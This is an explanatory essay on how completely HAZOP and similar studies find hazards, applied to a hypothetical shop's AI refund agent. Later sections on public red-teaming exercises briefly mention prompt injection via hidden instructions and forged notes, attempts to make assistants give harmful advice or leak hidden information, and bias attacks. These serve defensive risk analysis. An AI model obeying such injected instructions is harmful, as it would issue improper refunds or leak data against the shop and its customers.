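A guideword study can produce a test like the electric shock test only if someone on the team thinks of the shock. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tried to measure what share of hazards HAZOP teams find in chemical plants, oil and gas equipment and a defence project. Their results range from 24 to 95 per cent. Some teams were more skilled than others, but much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

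### What "complete" can mean

Someone who calls a HAZOP complete may mean that the team asked about every deviation, that it found every hazard, or that it foresaw every accident that later happened. Asking about every deviation is by far the easiest, because a patient team can work through any grid of questions. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten companies that ran offshore installations for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They say HAZOP is attractive partly because it covers deviations thoroughly, but warn that a team may consider a deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. In the fuel example, a team could ask about REVERSE flow, decide that the pump rules it out and move on. It would have filled in every cell of the worksheet but missed the fuel that would spill on the deck when the crew disconnected the hose.

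Sometimes nobody can check even the first claim, because a few companies in the survey recorded only the items that led to an action. A later reader could not tell whether the team had dismissed a question or never asked it.

*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and says that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. The second claim matters most to a company before launch, because a hazard that the team misses is also left out of every later step, and nobody estimates its likelihood or designs a safeguard for it.

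### Three ratios

Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observed that critics often called safety analysis incomplete, although hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. Suokas proposed three measures to fill the gap. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, write them as ratios:

| Measure | Number on top | Divided by |
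|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards that one person or team found | All hazards that anyone found in the experiment |
| Coverage | Hazards that the method found | All hazards found in the experiment that fall within the method's search |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method had found | All hazards in accident reports |

Suppose several methods together find 40 hazards in the refund agent, and 30 of them are of a kind a HAZOP is designed to find. If the HAZOP finds 27 of those 30, its coverage is 90 per cent, but it has found only 68 per cent of the full list. If later accident reports describe ten hazards and the HAZOP had listed seven of them, its validity is 70 per cent.

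None of these ratios uses the true number of hazards, because nobody knows it. Reliability and coverage ignore any hazard that everyone in the experiment missed. Validity avoids that problem but relies on accidents having occurred. Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may not cause one before a system is retired.

Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had already applied the measures to HAZOP and to a method for analysing work tasks. Suokas measured reliability by having separate analysts study the same object, coverage by comparing their results with those of other methods, and validity by comparing them with actual accidents. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP's coverage was 89 per cent and its validity 71 per cent.

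Agreement between analysts depended on what Suokas counted. In one of three experiments, reliability for hazards reached 100 per cent. It fell to as little as 50 per cent when Suokas also counted deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (permanent features of a workplace that make an accident more likely). So analysts could agree on what might hurt people but disagree on how it would happen. This disagreement matters because many safeguards work by removing a cause.

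In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysis missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards in one part of the system. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the search procedure, which is more like a set of hints than an algorithm, since the team uses guidewords to decide where to look but must identify the hazards itself. Suokas treated these results only as a basis for further research, and Caseley and colleagues knew of no published case of industry using the measures in the following two decades.

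### Comparing the analysis with accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used a larger set of accidents and disturbances, with 51 descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the factors that contributed to each event the analysts would have identified if they had applied four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP; FMEA; action error analysis, which looks for mistakes in each step of a procedure; and the management oversight and risk tree, a long checklist that includes management failings.

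| Type of contributor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 0.66 |
| Human | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All | 0.55 |

The 0.55 covers four methods together, so it isn't a score for HAZOP alone. It also rests on judgements about what analysts would have found, not on worksheets they had filled in. A judge who knows that a fitter left a valve open can easily imagine a team asking about that valve, so the figure may be too high.

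The differences between the rows are probably more informative than the total. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process. Suokas and Pyy expected analysts to cover management and information problems mostly in general terms, without naming the particular failing behind an incident. A team at the refund shop might likewise write "staff make mistakes" without mentioning the 200 approvals a day in January.

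Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that studies made after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. Their abstract doesn't name the studies. Suokas and Pyy's 0.55 would fit. Another candidate is a 2017 dissertation by Alshethry at Texas A&M, where Park and colleagues worked. Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator*, cite that dissertation for the finding that incomplete scenarios contributed to 52.5 per cent of incidents. But that figure includes incidents at sites where nobody had carried out a hazard analysis, and others where the analysts had ignored earlier incidents. Incidents at sites with no analysis can't be used to measure how much a HAZOP finds, so "about half" is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests.

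Figures based on accidents can also make a good analysis look poor. When a team finds a hazard, the company usually acts on it, so the accidents that still happen come disproportionately from the hazards the team missed. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, and a HAZOP finds 90 of them, which the company then safeguards. Over some years, each safeguarded hazard has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, and each missed hazard has a 10 per cent chance. The plant can then expect 0.9 accidents from the hazards the HAZOP found and 1.0 from the ten it missed. Investigators would conclude that the HAZOP had foreseen 47 per cent of accidents, although it had found 90 per cent of the hazards. The less the plants in Suokas and Pyy's study had already used the four methods, the less this effect distorts their result.

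### Comparing the analysis with a longer list

Researchers can measure how many hazards a HAZOP finds without waiting for accidents by comparing its results with a longer list of hazards from the same plant. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues made this comparison in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), while the Danish company Grindsted Products was designing and building a unit to recover methanol and another chemical in batches. The team included the engineer in charge of the design, the plant's safety officer and two risk analysts. They applied one method after another and noted what each added.

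The methods found about 200 significant hazards identifiable from the drawings. HAZOP alone found 35 per cent. Adding action error analysis brought the total to 99 per cent, and a checklist based on some 2,000 past accidents, followed by the safety officer's checks, found the rest. The total reaches 100 per cent by definition, because Taylor and colleagues assumed that they had found everything by then.

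Preparing the plant for operation revealed about 20 more hazards that the drawings could not have shown. One problem found at this stage was that opening a drain tap would have splashed hot water on the operator. The extra hazards lowered the share found at the desk to about 90 per cent, and HAZOP's own share to about 32 per cent. Taylor and colleagues called their account a "Half Term Report" because they wrote it just after the unit started up, and hazards that emerged in later years would lower both figures again.

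The low figure of 35 per cent depends heavily on what the team used as nodes. In the HAZOP, they examined tanks, pumps and pipes, before the operating procedures were available. In the action error analysis, they asked what would happen if each action in the procedure came too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object or not at all. These prompts closely resemble the HAZOP guide words EARLY, LATE, REVERSE, OTHER THAN and NO. A HAZOP that used the steps of the procedure as nodes would probably have found many of the same hazards, although it would have taken longer. The team spent about 15 person-hours in HAZOP meetings and 45 on the action error analysis.

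Taylor and colleagues also tested a printed list of common causes. In an earlier HAZOP of a related plant, the team had recorded nine possible disturbances for five pieces of equipment and made two changes to the design. Using the list, they recorded 19 disturbances for the corresponding equipment and made 12 changes. They thought the list helped most towards the end of a long session, when imagination and patience run low. The team also had more practice by then and a smaller plant to analyse, so the list may not explain the whole increase.

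A team can always find more hazards by writing down everything it can imagine, so Taylor and colleagues also estimated discrimination, the share of listed hazards that turn out to be real, at about 90 per cent. In a companion report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have looked for and which they have not investigated. A team can meet this aim, which is more modest than finding every hazard.

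A count of hazards found can make a study look more effective than it was. During final checks at the unit, the engineers discovered that a single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel and release boiling methanol. A count would credit the team with finding this hazard, because they had noticed the general problem months earlier. But they had described the necessary action ambiguously, and the company had fixed only part of the problem.

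Mukharror and colleagues report the newest and lowest measurement. They gave eight HAZOP teams the same drawing of a vessel that separates gas, water and light oil. Three experts with more than 12 years' experience each then agreed on 54 credible scenarios, using an American Petroleum Institute table of what can go wrong with pressure vessels. The teams found between 13 and 19 of the 54 (24 to 35 per cent), averaging 29 per cent.

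All eight teams considered excess pressure from a blocked outlet. None recorded corrosion, erosion or either of the two temperature scenarios. The examples Mukharror and colleagues give of the teams' deviations all concern flow, pressure and level, so the teams may have left out temperature altogether, as the fuel worksheet left out the level in the tank. Teams with more experienced facilitators found more scenarios, and experience accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how many they found, though this is a loose estimate from only eight teams. The best team found barely a third of the scenarios on the list.

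The list itself makes the teams look worse than they were. One valve on the water pump's outlet appears four times as a cause, because its failure could burst the separator, damage the pump, carry liquid into a compressor or lead to corrosion. A team that wrote one row about the valve and recommended an alarm might receive credit for one scenario in four. The experts also started from a table that had most of the answers in it, which the teams may not have had. (Mukharror and colleagues compare their result with 22 per cent for Taylor's distillation unit, but Taylor's own report gives 35.)

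Teams also overlook safeguards that are already on the drawings. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compares the safeguards in 16 oil and gas worksheets with those on the corresponding diagrams. Mukharror and colleagues report that the share teams had listed ranged from 12 to 83 per cent. A team that overlooks a safeguard will misjudge the risk, although these figures do not measure the share of hazards found.

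Software can find some of the hazards a HAZOP team misses. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than 30 years of using programs to generate deviations and their causes, including several full-scale validation studies. Combining the programs with a human team significantly improved the quality of the HAZOP but saved only a little time.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

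Most companies have neither years of accident reports nor a panel of experts to write a reference list of hazards. If two teams study the same system separately, the company can estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap between their lists. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag some fish from a lake, put them back, and then check what share of a second catch has tags.

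In hazard analysis, the first team's list serves as the tagged fish. Call the unknown total N, the first team's count N1, the second team's count N2 and the number on both lists N12. The first team has found a share N1/N of all hazards. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all hazards, the first team should have found about the same share of it, so

N12/N2 = N1/N, and therefore N = N1 × N2 / N12.

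In one example, the first team finds 20 hazards, the second finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's hazards, so its 20 are about half of all the hazards, and the total is about 40. Together the teams found 35 different hazards, so about five remain to be found.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a vehicle or other mobile platform on land. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on the related safety work. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through, and a different auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

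| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 | 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9 |
| Contractor 1's share of the total | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's share of the total | 49% | 88% |

The formula's estimate of the number of hazards that both contractors had missed falls from 11 or 12 halfway through to about one by the end. Caseley and colleagues found this encouraging and thought it might be reasonable to expect to identify 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early in a project.

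The estimate is sensitive to how the auditor matches the lists. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". These look like the same hazard, but the second could also mean that the noise reveals soldiers' position to an enemy. One contractor wrote only "Human error", while the other listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. If a stricter auditor had matched 30 hazards at the end instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and the number missed by both contractors would have risen from one to about four.

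The contractors were also designing different equipment, so some unmatched hazards may have existed in only one design, which would make the estimated total too high. But the lists did reveal some plain omissions, such as excessive vibration, which only one contractor had listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other had. The Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions, which may have been more useful than the estimate.

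The contractors agreed less about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. Seven ratings differed by one level and three by two levels. For the remaining two hazards, one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other wrote "catastrophic". Some of these differences arose because one design used more toxic materials. But where the designs don't differ, a contractor who wrongly calls a hazard negligible will probably do as little about it as one who never found it.

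### When both teams find the easy hazards

Capture-recapture assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always false, which makes an analysis look more complete than it is.

Suppose two teams study a system that has 100 hazards. Forty are obvious, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of them. The other 60 are obscure, and the chance is 10 per cent. On average, each team finds 36 obvious hazards and six obscure ones, or 42 in all. The two teams' lists have an average of 33 hazards in common: 40 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4 obvious ones and 60 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.6 obscure ones.

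The formula gives 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53 hazards. Each team appears to have found 79 per cent of the total but has found only 42 per cent. Together they have listed 51 hazards, so the company would think that two or three remained, when the true number is 49. A nearly complete analysis would produce the defence project's final figures of 46 hazards found and 46.9 estimated, but so would two teams with the same blind spots.

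Caseley and colleagues give an extreme case in which one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of them among the first team's 30. The formula then estimates a total of 30, which implies that the first team found every hazard. But the second team may have done a cursory job and noted only the obvious hazards.

The estimate can also be too high. If the refund shop asked returns staff and software engineers to make separate lists, the staff might find 12 hazards and the engineers ten, with only two on both lists. The estimated total would be 60, but the lists contain only 20 different hazards. Much of the gap of 40 would arise because the two groups know about different things, rather than because both had missed that many hazards.

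The most favourable result for HAZOP comes from the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOP studies. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams study the same unit. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80 per cent and that each team missed 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios the other found. The consultancy has a commercial interest in concluding that well-run studies find nearly everything, and it doesn't report how many scenarios the teams found or how it matched them.

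Even the 80 per cent figure is ambiguous. If each team made 100 findings, it could mean that 80 were on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 125. It could also mean that shared findings made up 80 per cent of the combined list, which gives about 89 shared findings and an estimated total of about 112. Expert teams with similar training are likely to share blind spots, so the share of major scenarios that both teams missed could be much larger than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure shows how much a second team of the same kind would add, which helps in deciding whether to pay for one.

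The consultancy says its results depend on accurate drawings, experienced leaders and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance, among other conditions. It also says that more than 80 per cent of the HAZOPs it has audited neglected those three operations. Because its own teams studied them separately, their method was closer to Taylor's combination of HAZOP and action error analysis than to the HAZOP that scored 35 per cent.

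### Why the figures differ

| Source | Items counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukharror and colleagues | Scenarios | 54 scenarios agreed by experts | 24–35% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Hazards visible on drawings | Everything that all the methods found | 35% for HAZOP, 99% with action error analysis |
| Suokas and Pyy | Contributors to incidents | 69 incident descriptions | 55% for four methods together |
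| Suokas | Hazards | Accident reports | 71% |
| Suokas | Hazards within HAZOP's scope | Findings of other methods | 89% |
| Caseley and colleagues | Hazards | Total estimated from two lists | 49–67% halfway, 85–88% at the end |
| Process Improvement Institute | Major scenarios | Another expert team's list | 95% |

A HAZOP team tends to find a larger share of the hazards on a comparison list when the list comes from a similar team than when it comes from a different method, a set of accidents or a long technical table. Similar people who study the same drawings in the same way think of similar hazards, so the high results are better evidence of consistency between teams than of how much they miss. The other sources include hazards that none of the teams considered, which makes the low results better evidence of what teams miss.

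In most of these figures, every hazard also counts equally. Taylor and colleagues also define completeness as the share of the total expected loss that the analysis identifies, but they report their results only as counts of hazards. The two measures can differ widely. If the refund team finds nine faults that would each cost £100 a year but misses the dangerous kettle, with an expected cost of £50,000, it has found 90 per cent of the hazards and less than 2 per cent of the expected loss.

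### Why there is no percentage for AI

There is no meaningful figure for the share of the agent's hazards that the refund shop's worksheet contains. Figures such as 35, 70 or 90 per cent each depend on the method, the comparison list and the kind of system.

In a chemical plant, physics limits what can happen at a node. Taylor and colleagues argue that a HAZOP can be logically complete within a model of the plant that accounts for all its mass and energy, even though the team will still overlook causes in practice. Nobody has an equivalent model for a customer's message. Refund agents also lack anything like the pressure-vessel table that gave Mukharror and colleagues their 54 scenarios, so an expert panel would have to create the list of scenarios as well as check the teams against it.

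Hazards are also harder to count. The forged manager's note is one row in the refund worksheet, but the testers turned it into 20 messages, and an attacker could write thousands. If each kind of trick counts as a separate hazard, the team's score falls sharply even though its understanding hasn't changed. Tricks that failed on the old version of the model may also work on a new one, which changes the total number of hazards while the worksheet stays the same.

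The mix of causes also differs. The refund agent has no pipes or vessels, and several of its worst hazards come from the shop's own rules and from staff who trust a note. Suokas and Pyy's lower figures, for human and management contributors, may therefore be a better guide than their total to how much a HAZOP of the agent would miss. But their incidents happened in process plants in the 1980s, and nobody knows what share of a language model's misjudgements a HAZOP would have found. If Leveson is right about the older methods, all these figures probably overstate how much a HAZOP finds in systems that depend on computers.

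A company can still learn something from comparing two of its own hazard lists. If two similar teams study the same refund agent and their lists barely overlap, at least one team has missed a great deal, and probably both have. Nearly identical lists are only weak reassurance, since both teams may have found only the obvious hazards. The company should look first at the hazards that only one team listed, as the Ministry of Defence did, and treat the estimated total number of hazards as a rough guide.

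After launch, the shop could also check each incident against the worksheet and record whether the team had listed it and whether anyone had acted on that row. This would measure validity for the shop's own agent, but slowly. If the team had listed seven of the first ten incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of incidents listed would run from about 35 to 93 per cent.

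## Whether non-specialists can do the analysis

Most of the teams in these measurements consisted of engineers or professional safety analysts. A shop that is about to launch a refund agent may employ no safety analysts and only one or two engineers, so it needs to know how much of a guideword study its other staff could do. That depends on which expertise they lack, because a study draws on three kinds:

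- Expertise in hazard analysis means knowing how to choose nodes, put the questions and recognise when a team has dismissed a deviation too quickly.
- Technical expertise means knowing how the parts of the system fit together and what they do when something fails.
- Knowledge of the work means knowing what customers ask for, what the rules require and what staff really do on a busy day.

People often have one kind of relevant knowledge without the others. For example, a returns clerk may know more about refunds than any of their coworkers but nothing about hazard analysis or language models.

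### What a standard HAZOP team knows

Not everyone in a standard HAZOP needs training in hazard analysis. ASEMS Online describes a team with "substantial experience of the system or design", and lists the use of operating staff's experience as an advantage. Crawley considers a good facilitator more important to a study's success than training for the other members. The facilitator therefore supplies most of the hazard analysis, and the others supply technical expertise and knowledge of the work.

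A returns clerk would fit easily into a HAZOP team that has an engineer and a trained facilitator. A group of clerks with neither would not be carrying out a HAZOP in the usual sense, even if they used all eleven guidewords, and results from chemical plants are little evidence of how well they would do. In the invented refund worksheet, a shop employee could complete three of the ten rows, but four need an engineer and three need testing. Without an engineer, the clerks might leave those four rows blank or, worse, trust safeguards that do not work.

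### A test with clinic staff

The closest test of whether beginners can do the analysis comes from healthcare. A service in north London runs clinics where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients usually come every six to eight weeks for a test of how quickly their blood clots, and the pharmacist decides the next dose. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops for the service's staff on the same day.

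Each workshop had five participants: three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. They knew the work and the software, but none of the ten had used a hazard analysis method before. Two experienced facilitators led both workshops.

Both groups used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The first group spent two hours on a SWIFT. At each step, the facilitators asked what would happen if something departed from normal practice, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients. That question is the guideword NO applied to a step in a procedure, so the workshop was closer to a quick HAZOP than most SWIFTs are. The second group spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA for healthcare. It also rated how likely and how severe each failure was, and decided which ones to analyze further.

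The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72. Two of the researchers then compared the lists. At first they agreed only moderately on which risks matched, so they added a category for partial matches. For example, one group had listed patients' transport needs and the other had listed special requirements in general.

| Step | SWIFT risks | FMEA risks | SWIFT risks with a full match on the FMEA list |
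|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the list of patients | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Invite the patient | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Schedule the appointment | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Obtain recent medical history | 13 | 14 | 6 |
| Test the blood | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Decide the dose and next appointment | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Conclude the appointment | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 72 | 17 |

If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA group found 37 per cent of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32 per cent of the FMEA group's. Potts and colleagues applied capture-recapture to this overlap and estimated that there were 190 risks in all. Together the groups found about 110 different risks (61 + 72, minus about 23 in common), or 58 per cent of the estimated total, while neither group alone found 40 per cent.

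The 58 per cent figure depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. If they count in full, the estimated total falls to about 150, of which the two groups together found 69 per cent. If they don't count, the total rises to about 258 and the share falls to 45 per cent.

The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk of giving a patient the wrong documents.

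It is hard to say how much of this disagreement came from inexperience, because the groups used different methods and the SWIFT group had much less time. The SWIFT group listed 16 risks at the first step and only five at the last, while the FMEA group listed eight and 12, so the SWIFT group may have been hurrying by the end. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time. But Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and still had few risks in common. In the defence project, the professional contractors' lists overlapped more than the clinic groups' did, even halfway through, but the contractors used similar methods and had far more time. No trained analysts studied the clinic, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

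### What both clinic groups missed

Potts and colleagues also compared the lists with what the service had already learned from incident investigations, staff interviews and regular governance board meetings. The investigations and interviews had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both groups largely missed it.

Part of this failure came from the diagram, which covered only the tasks under the service's direct control, so the facilitators had no reason to ask about a family doctor's message that never arrived. The diagram also left out the suitability of the rooms and the reliability of the blood-testing machine, and the groups said little about either.

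Patients' understanding of their treatment was another central concern in the earlier work. The SWIFT group did not record it. The FMEA group raised it but "parked" the discussion because it did not fit the procedure. That group did list one narrow form of the problem, a patient who doesn't understand a new dose.

Other omissions are harder to blame on the diagram. Blood tests were on it, but neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, perhaps because people who handle needles every day no longer think of them as a hazard worth reporting. Neither group considered that the clinic's electronic record might differ from the paper record the patient carries. A patient might have thought of this, but neither group included one.

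The dangerous kettle at the refund shop is a similar case, because withdrawing it from sale is not the agent's job. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. The shop could do this at the end of each meeting.

Staff may also leave things out when they describe their own work. Heideveld‐Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, reviewed 20 studies of care before, during and after surgery. In one, observers reported 65 departures from the expected course per 100 operations, while handwritten report cards yielded seven and the electronic reporting system yielded one. A facilitator's questions would probably bring out more than a report card does, but the gap is large enough to justify having someone watch the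 returns desk for a day before the team writes its design intents.

### What a facilitator does

Both clinic groups had experienced facilitators, so their results don't show that staff could have managed without one. Crawley, who co-wrote the British chemical engineers' guide to HAZOP, recalls that many leaders in the 1980s had only a few days' exposure to the method. They often just read out each pairing of parameter and guideword, adding nothing to prompt discussion.

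Crawley recommends starting with a concrete event rather than announcing "no flow". The facilitator asks what would happen if a particular pump stopped or valve closed, and then what else could stop the flow. For the hand-over node in the refund study, the facilitator might ask what the agent does when a customer mentions a problem unrelated to money, and then which such messages staff would want to see.

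According to Crawley, facilitators should challenge what people say but never identify a hazard themselves, even if they have seen it before, because doing so can demotivate the team. This is good advice when the other members know the technology, but it is riskier when none of them has worked with language models. If only the facilitator knows that customers can hide instructions in a message, the team may never record the hazard. A sensible compromise would be for the facilitator to let the team finish a node and then bring out a checklist, as a SWIFT leader does.

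Facilitators also have to notice unspoken disagreement. A team member may be in awe of a colleague or lack the confidence to object. Crawley looks for a slight shake of the head, a raised eyebrow or an "errr!", and draws that person into the discussion. At the shop, the engineer might explain that a label on each request prevents double refunds. A clerk who has seen customers refunded twice might assume that the engineer knows better. The facilitator should ask the clerk what happened in those cases.

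Sometimes a person needs time to work out an idea. Crawley describes an investigation into why a tank on an offshore platform had collapsed. After rejecting several explanations, the investigators did a HAZOP of the connected equipment. After one guideword, a team member said, with long pauses, that liquid might collect in the vent and create a vacuum, which would make the tank collapse. If someone had interrupted during the first pause, the team might have lost the explanation. Crawley doubts that a HAZOP before the accident would have found the problem.

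Tiredness can overcome a team in less than five minutes. The usual signs are that people respond slowly to prompts or suddenly have little useful to say. Crawley advises stopping at once, even in the middle of a node, because trying to revive the discussion will probably fail.

Gradual tiredness is harder to detect. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes an eight-day HAZOP with 12 full-time participants, including the facilitator and scribe. Their working days tended to get shorter in the second week. They may have been getting tired, or have relaxed because the study was on schedule. Turner could not tell which, because nobody had recorded how long each row took. Engineers commonly find that such workshops speed up as they go on, and Turner proposes that the scribe note when each row begins. The shop could then see whether its last node, the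 hand-over to staff, received much less attention than the first.

A facilitator cannot correct every problem. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) holds the leader responsible for the quality of the review but warns that organisational faults can also spoil it. The shop would have such a fault if it could not spare its engineer for the meetings.

Most of this advice comes from practitioners' experience, not from experiments, and the available measurements are mixed. In Mukharror and colleagues' test, the more successful teams had more experienced facilitators. But in one of Suokas's cases, reported by Caseley and colleagues, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Both results may be right, because leading a team is a different task from searching for hazards. One case doesn't show that experience is a disadvantage, but it is a reason not to rely on a single expert's list.

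### Members of the public as red teamers

Red teaming may be easier for beginners, because they can usually tell at once from the model's reply whether an attempt has worked. Organisers of several exercises have invited large numbers of people to take part.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three exercises from 2024. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of testing, helped run all three and employs several of the paper's authors. They therefore had an interest in concluding that the approach produces meaningful results.

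The first exercise was part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It took place online, was open to any adult living in the United States, and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a television guide reveal how stories end. NIST (2025) gave them instructions that anyone could follow. For the travel assistant, one suggested goal was to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

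However, the public participants were not necessarily non-specialists, because the organisers specifically invited AI researchers, cybersecurity professionals, software engineers and lawyers, among others. Kennedy and colleagues don't report a success rate or how many participants had no technical background. In NIST's own results, trained annotators made 267 calibrated judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, and in 49 of them they concluded that it had. But those judgements cover ordinary use and fixed lists of prompts as well as the red teamers' conversations, so the count doesn't measure how well the public did.

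NIST's results suggest that people who aren't attacking a system can notice different problems. NIST scored three applications for risk on a scale up to ten. Red teaming produced higher scores than ordinary use for the travel assistant and the meal planner, but for the television guide ordinary use scored 4.29 and red teaming 3.55. This was because ordinary users judged the television guide more harshly in questionnaires than red teamers did. NIST presents these scores only as examples, so they are weak evidence.

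The second exercise took place at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. The organisers chose red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise and divided them into two teams, which tested office software and models from four companies. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to Briefly's *Inside the Biden Administration's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. Because these were the most successful volunteers, the result doesn't show what an average member of the public could do.

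The third exercise is more relevant to the returns clerk, because the organisers chose many of the participants for their knowledge of a subject other than AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited people from nine countries to look for biased answers from four language models, in English and in regional languages. Campaign Asia reports that the 54 people who took part in person were experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They produced 1,335 successful attacks, or about 25 each. More than 300 others took part online and made 3,104 submissions. The organisers confirmed 1,887 of these, or about six per person. The two groups worked under different conditions, so their rates are not directly comparable. In 86 per cent of the bias incidents, a single prompt was enough to produce the biased answer.

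The organisers did not confirm the other 39 per cent of the online submissions. A company that invites the public to test its system therefore needs people who can check many reports and who know enough about the subject to recognise a real problem.

Some of the Singapore participants also helped define the risks. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, experts from each country described how stereotypes appear in their country during online workshops held before the tests. This is fairly close to hazard analysis by people who know the subject, although IMDA had already chosen bias as the subject.

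A smaller study suggests that people who have experienced a harm themselves can quickly get a model to produce it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups spent up to 45 minutes each trying to make a language model produce harmful replies. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded and 14 had unclear results. The participants found the work demanding, and effort scored highest on a standard workload questionnaire. Short sessions seem wise, especially when the insults are about the testers themselves.

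Harder tasks separate participants more clearly. In January 2026, IMDA asked more than 80 people to extract hidden information from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. Their backgrounds ranged from cybersecurity to sociology, and all had hands-on training beforehand. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) records that everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved them all.

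In all these exercises, the organisers chose the type of harm and the participants looked for ways to produce it. A guideword team also has to discover the harm. The results are therefore good evidence that people without technical training can help test an AI system, but much weaker evidence that they could lead an analysis of what might go wrong with it.

### A team for an AI deployment

For the refund agent, the evidence supports a mixed team in which most people need no training in hazard analysis. No published study appears to have tested such a team on an AI deployment, so the case for even the well-supported roles is partly inferred from other industries.

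| Role | Who could do it at the shop | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Someone trained in guideword studies who did not design the agent | Standard practice and the results of Mukharror and colleagues |
| People who know the work | A returns clerk and someone who handles complaints | Standard practice, the clinic workshops and Guiochet's robot projects |
| Engineer | The person who connected the agent to the payment software | Standard practice |
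| Specialist in language models | A red teamer or an experienced developer | Inference: a shop's engineer may not know how models misjudge messages |
| Someone from outside the refund process | The person who can withdraw a product from sale | Inference from what the clinic groups missed |
| Scribe | Someone who understands the software well enough to record the discussion accurately | Crawley's experience with secretaries who did not |

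The shop may have to hire the facilitator for a few days. The engineer could also be the language model specialist if he or she has enough experience with such models, or perhaps if a language model can supply some of that knowledge. The clerk and the complaints handler should both attend, because they do different parts of the work and can correct each other, and because a clerk alone among technical staff may find it harder to speak up. The recommendation to include both is also an inference, since nobody has compared teams with one such member and teams with two.

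Team members don't need a long course. Crawley recommends that a team read about past accidents before it meets, and the shop's team could do the same with a collection of AI incidents. The team could then practise on one simple node, such as order lookup.

A company that cannot fill every role should claim less for the study. If no engineer is available, the team should record technical questions as unanswered instead of guessing. If nobody has led a guideword study before, the staff can still have a useful discussion, but the company should treat the result as a list of concerns, not as evidence of a complete search.

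Other staff can help once there is something to test. The research organisation NORC formed a five-person team to test an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. None of the five had worked on the project. The team included health researchers, data scientists and non-technical staff who acted as ordinary users. The shop could likewise ask a few employees from other departments to pose as customers and request refunds.

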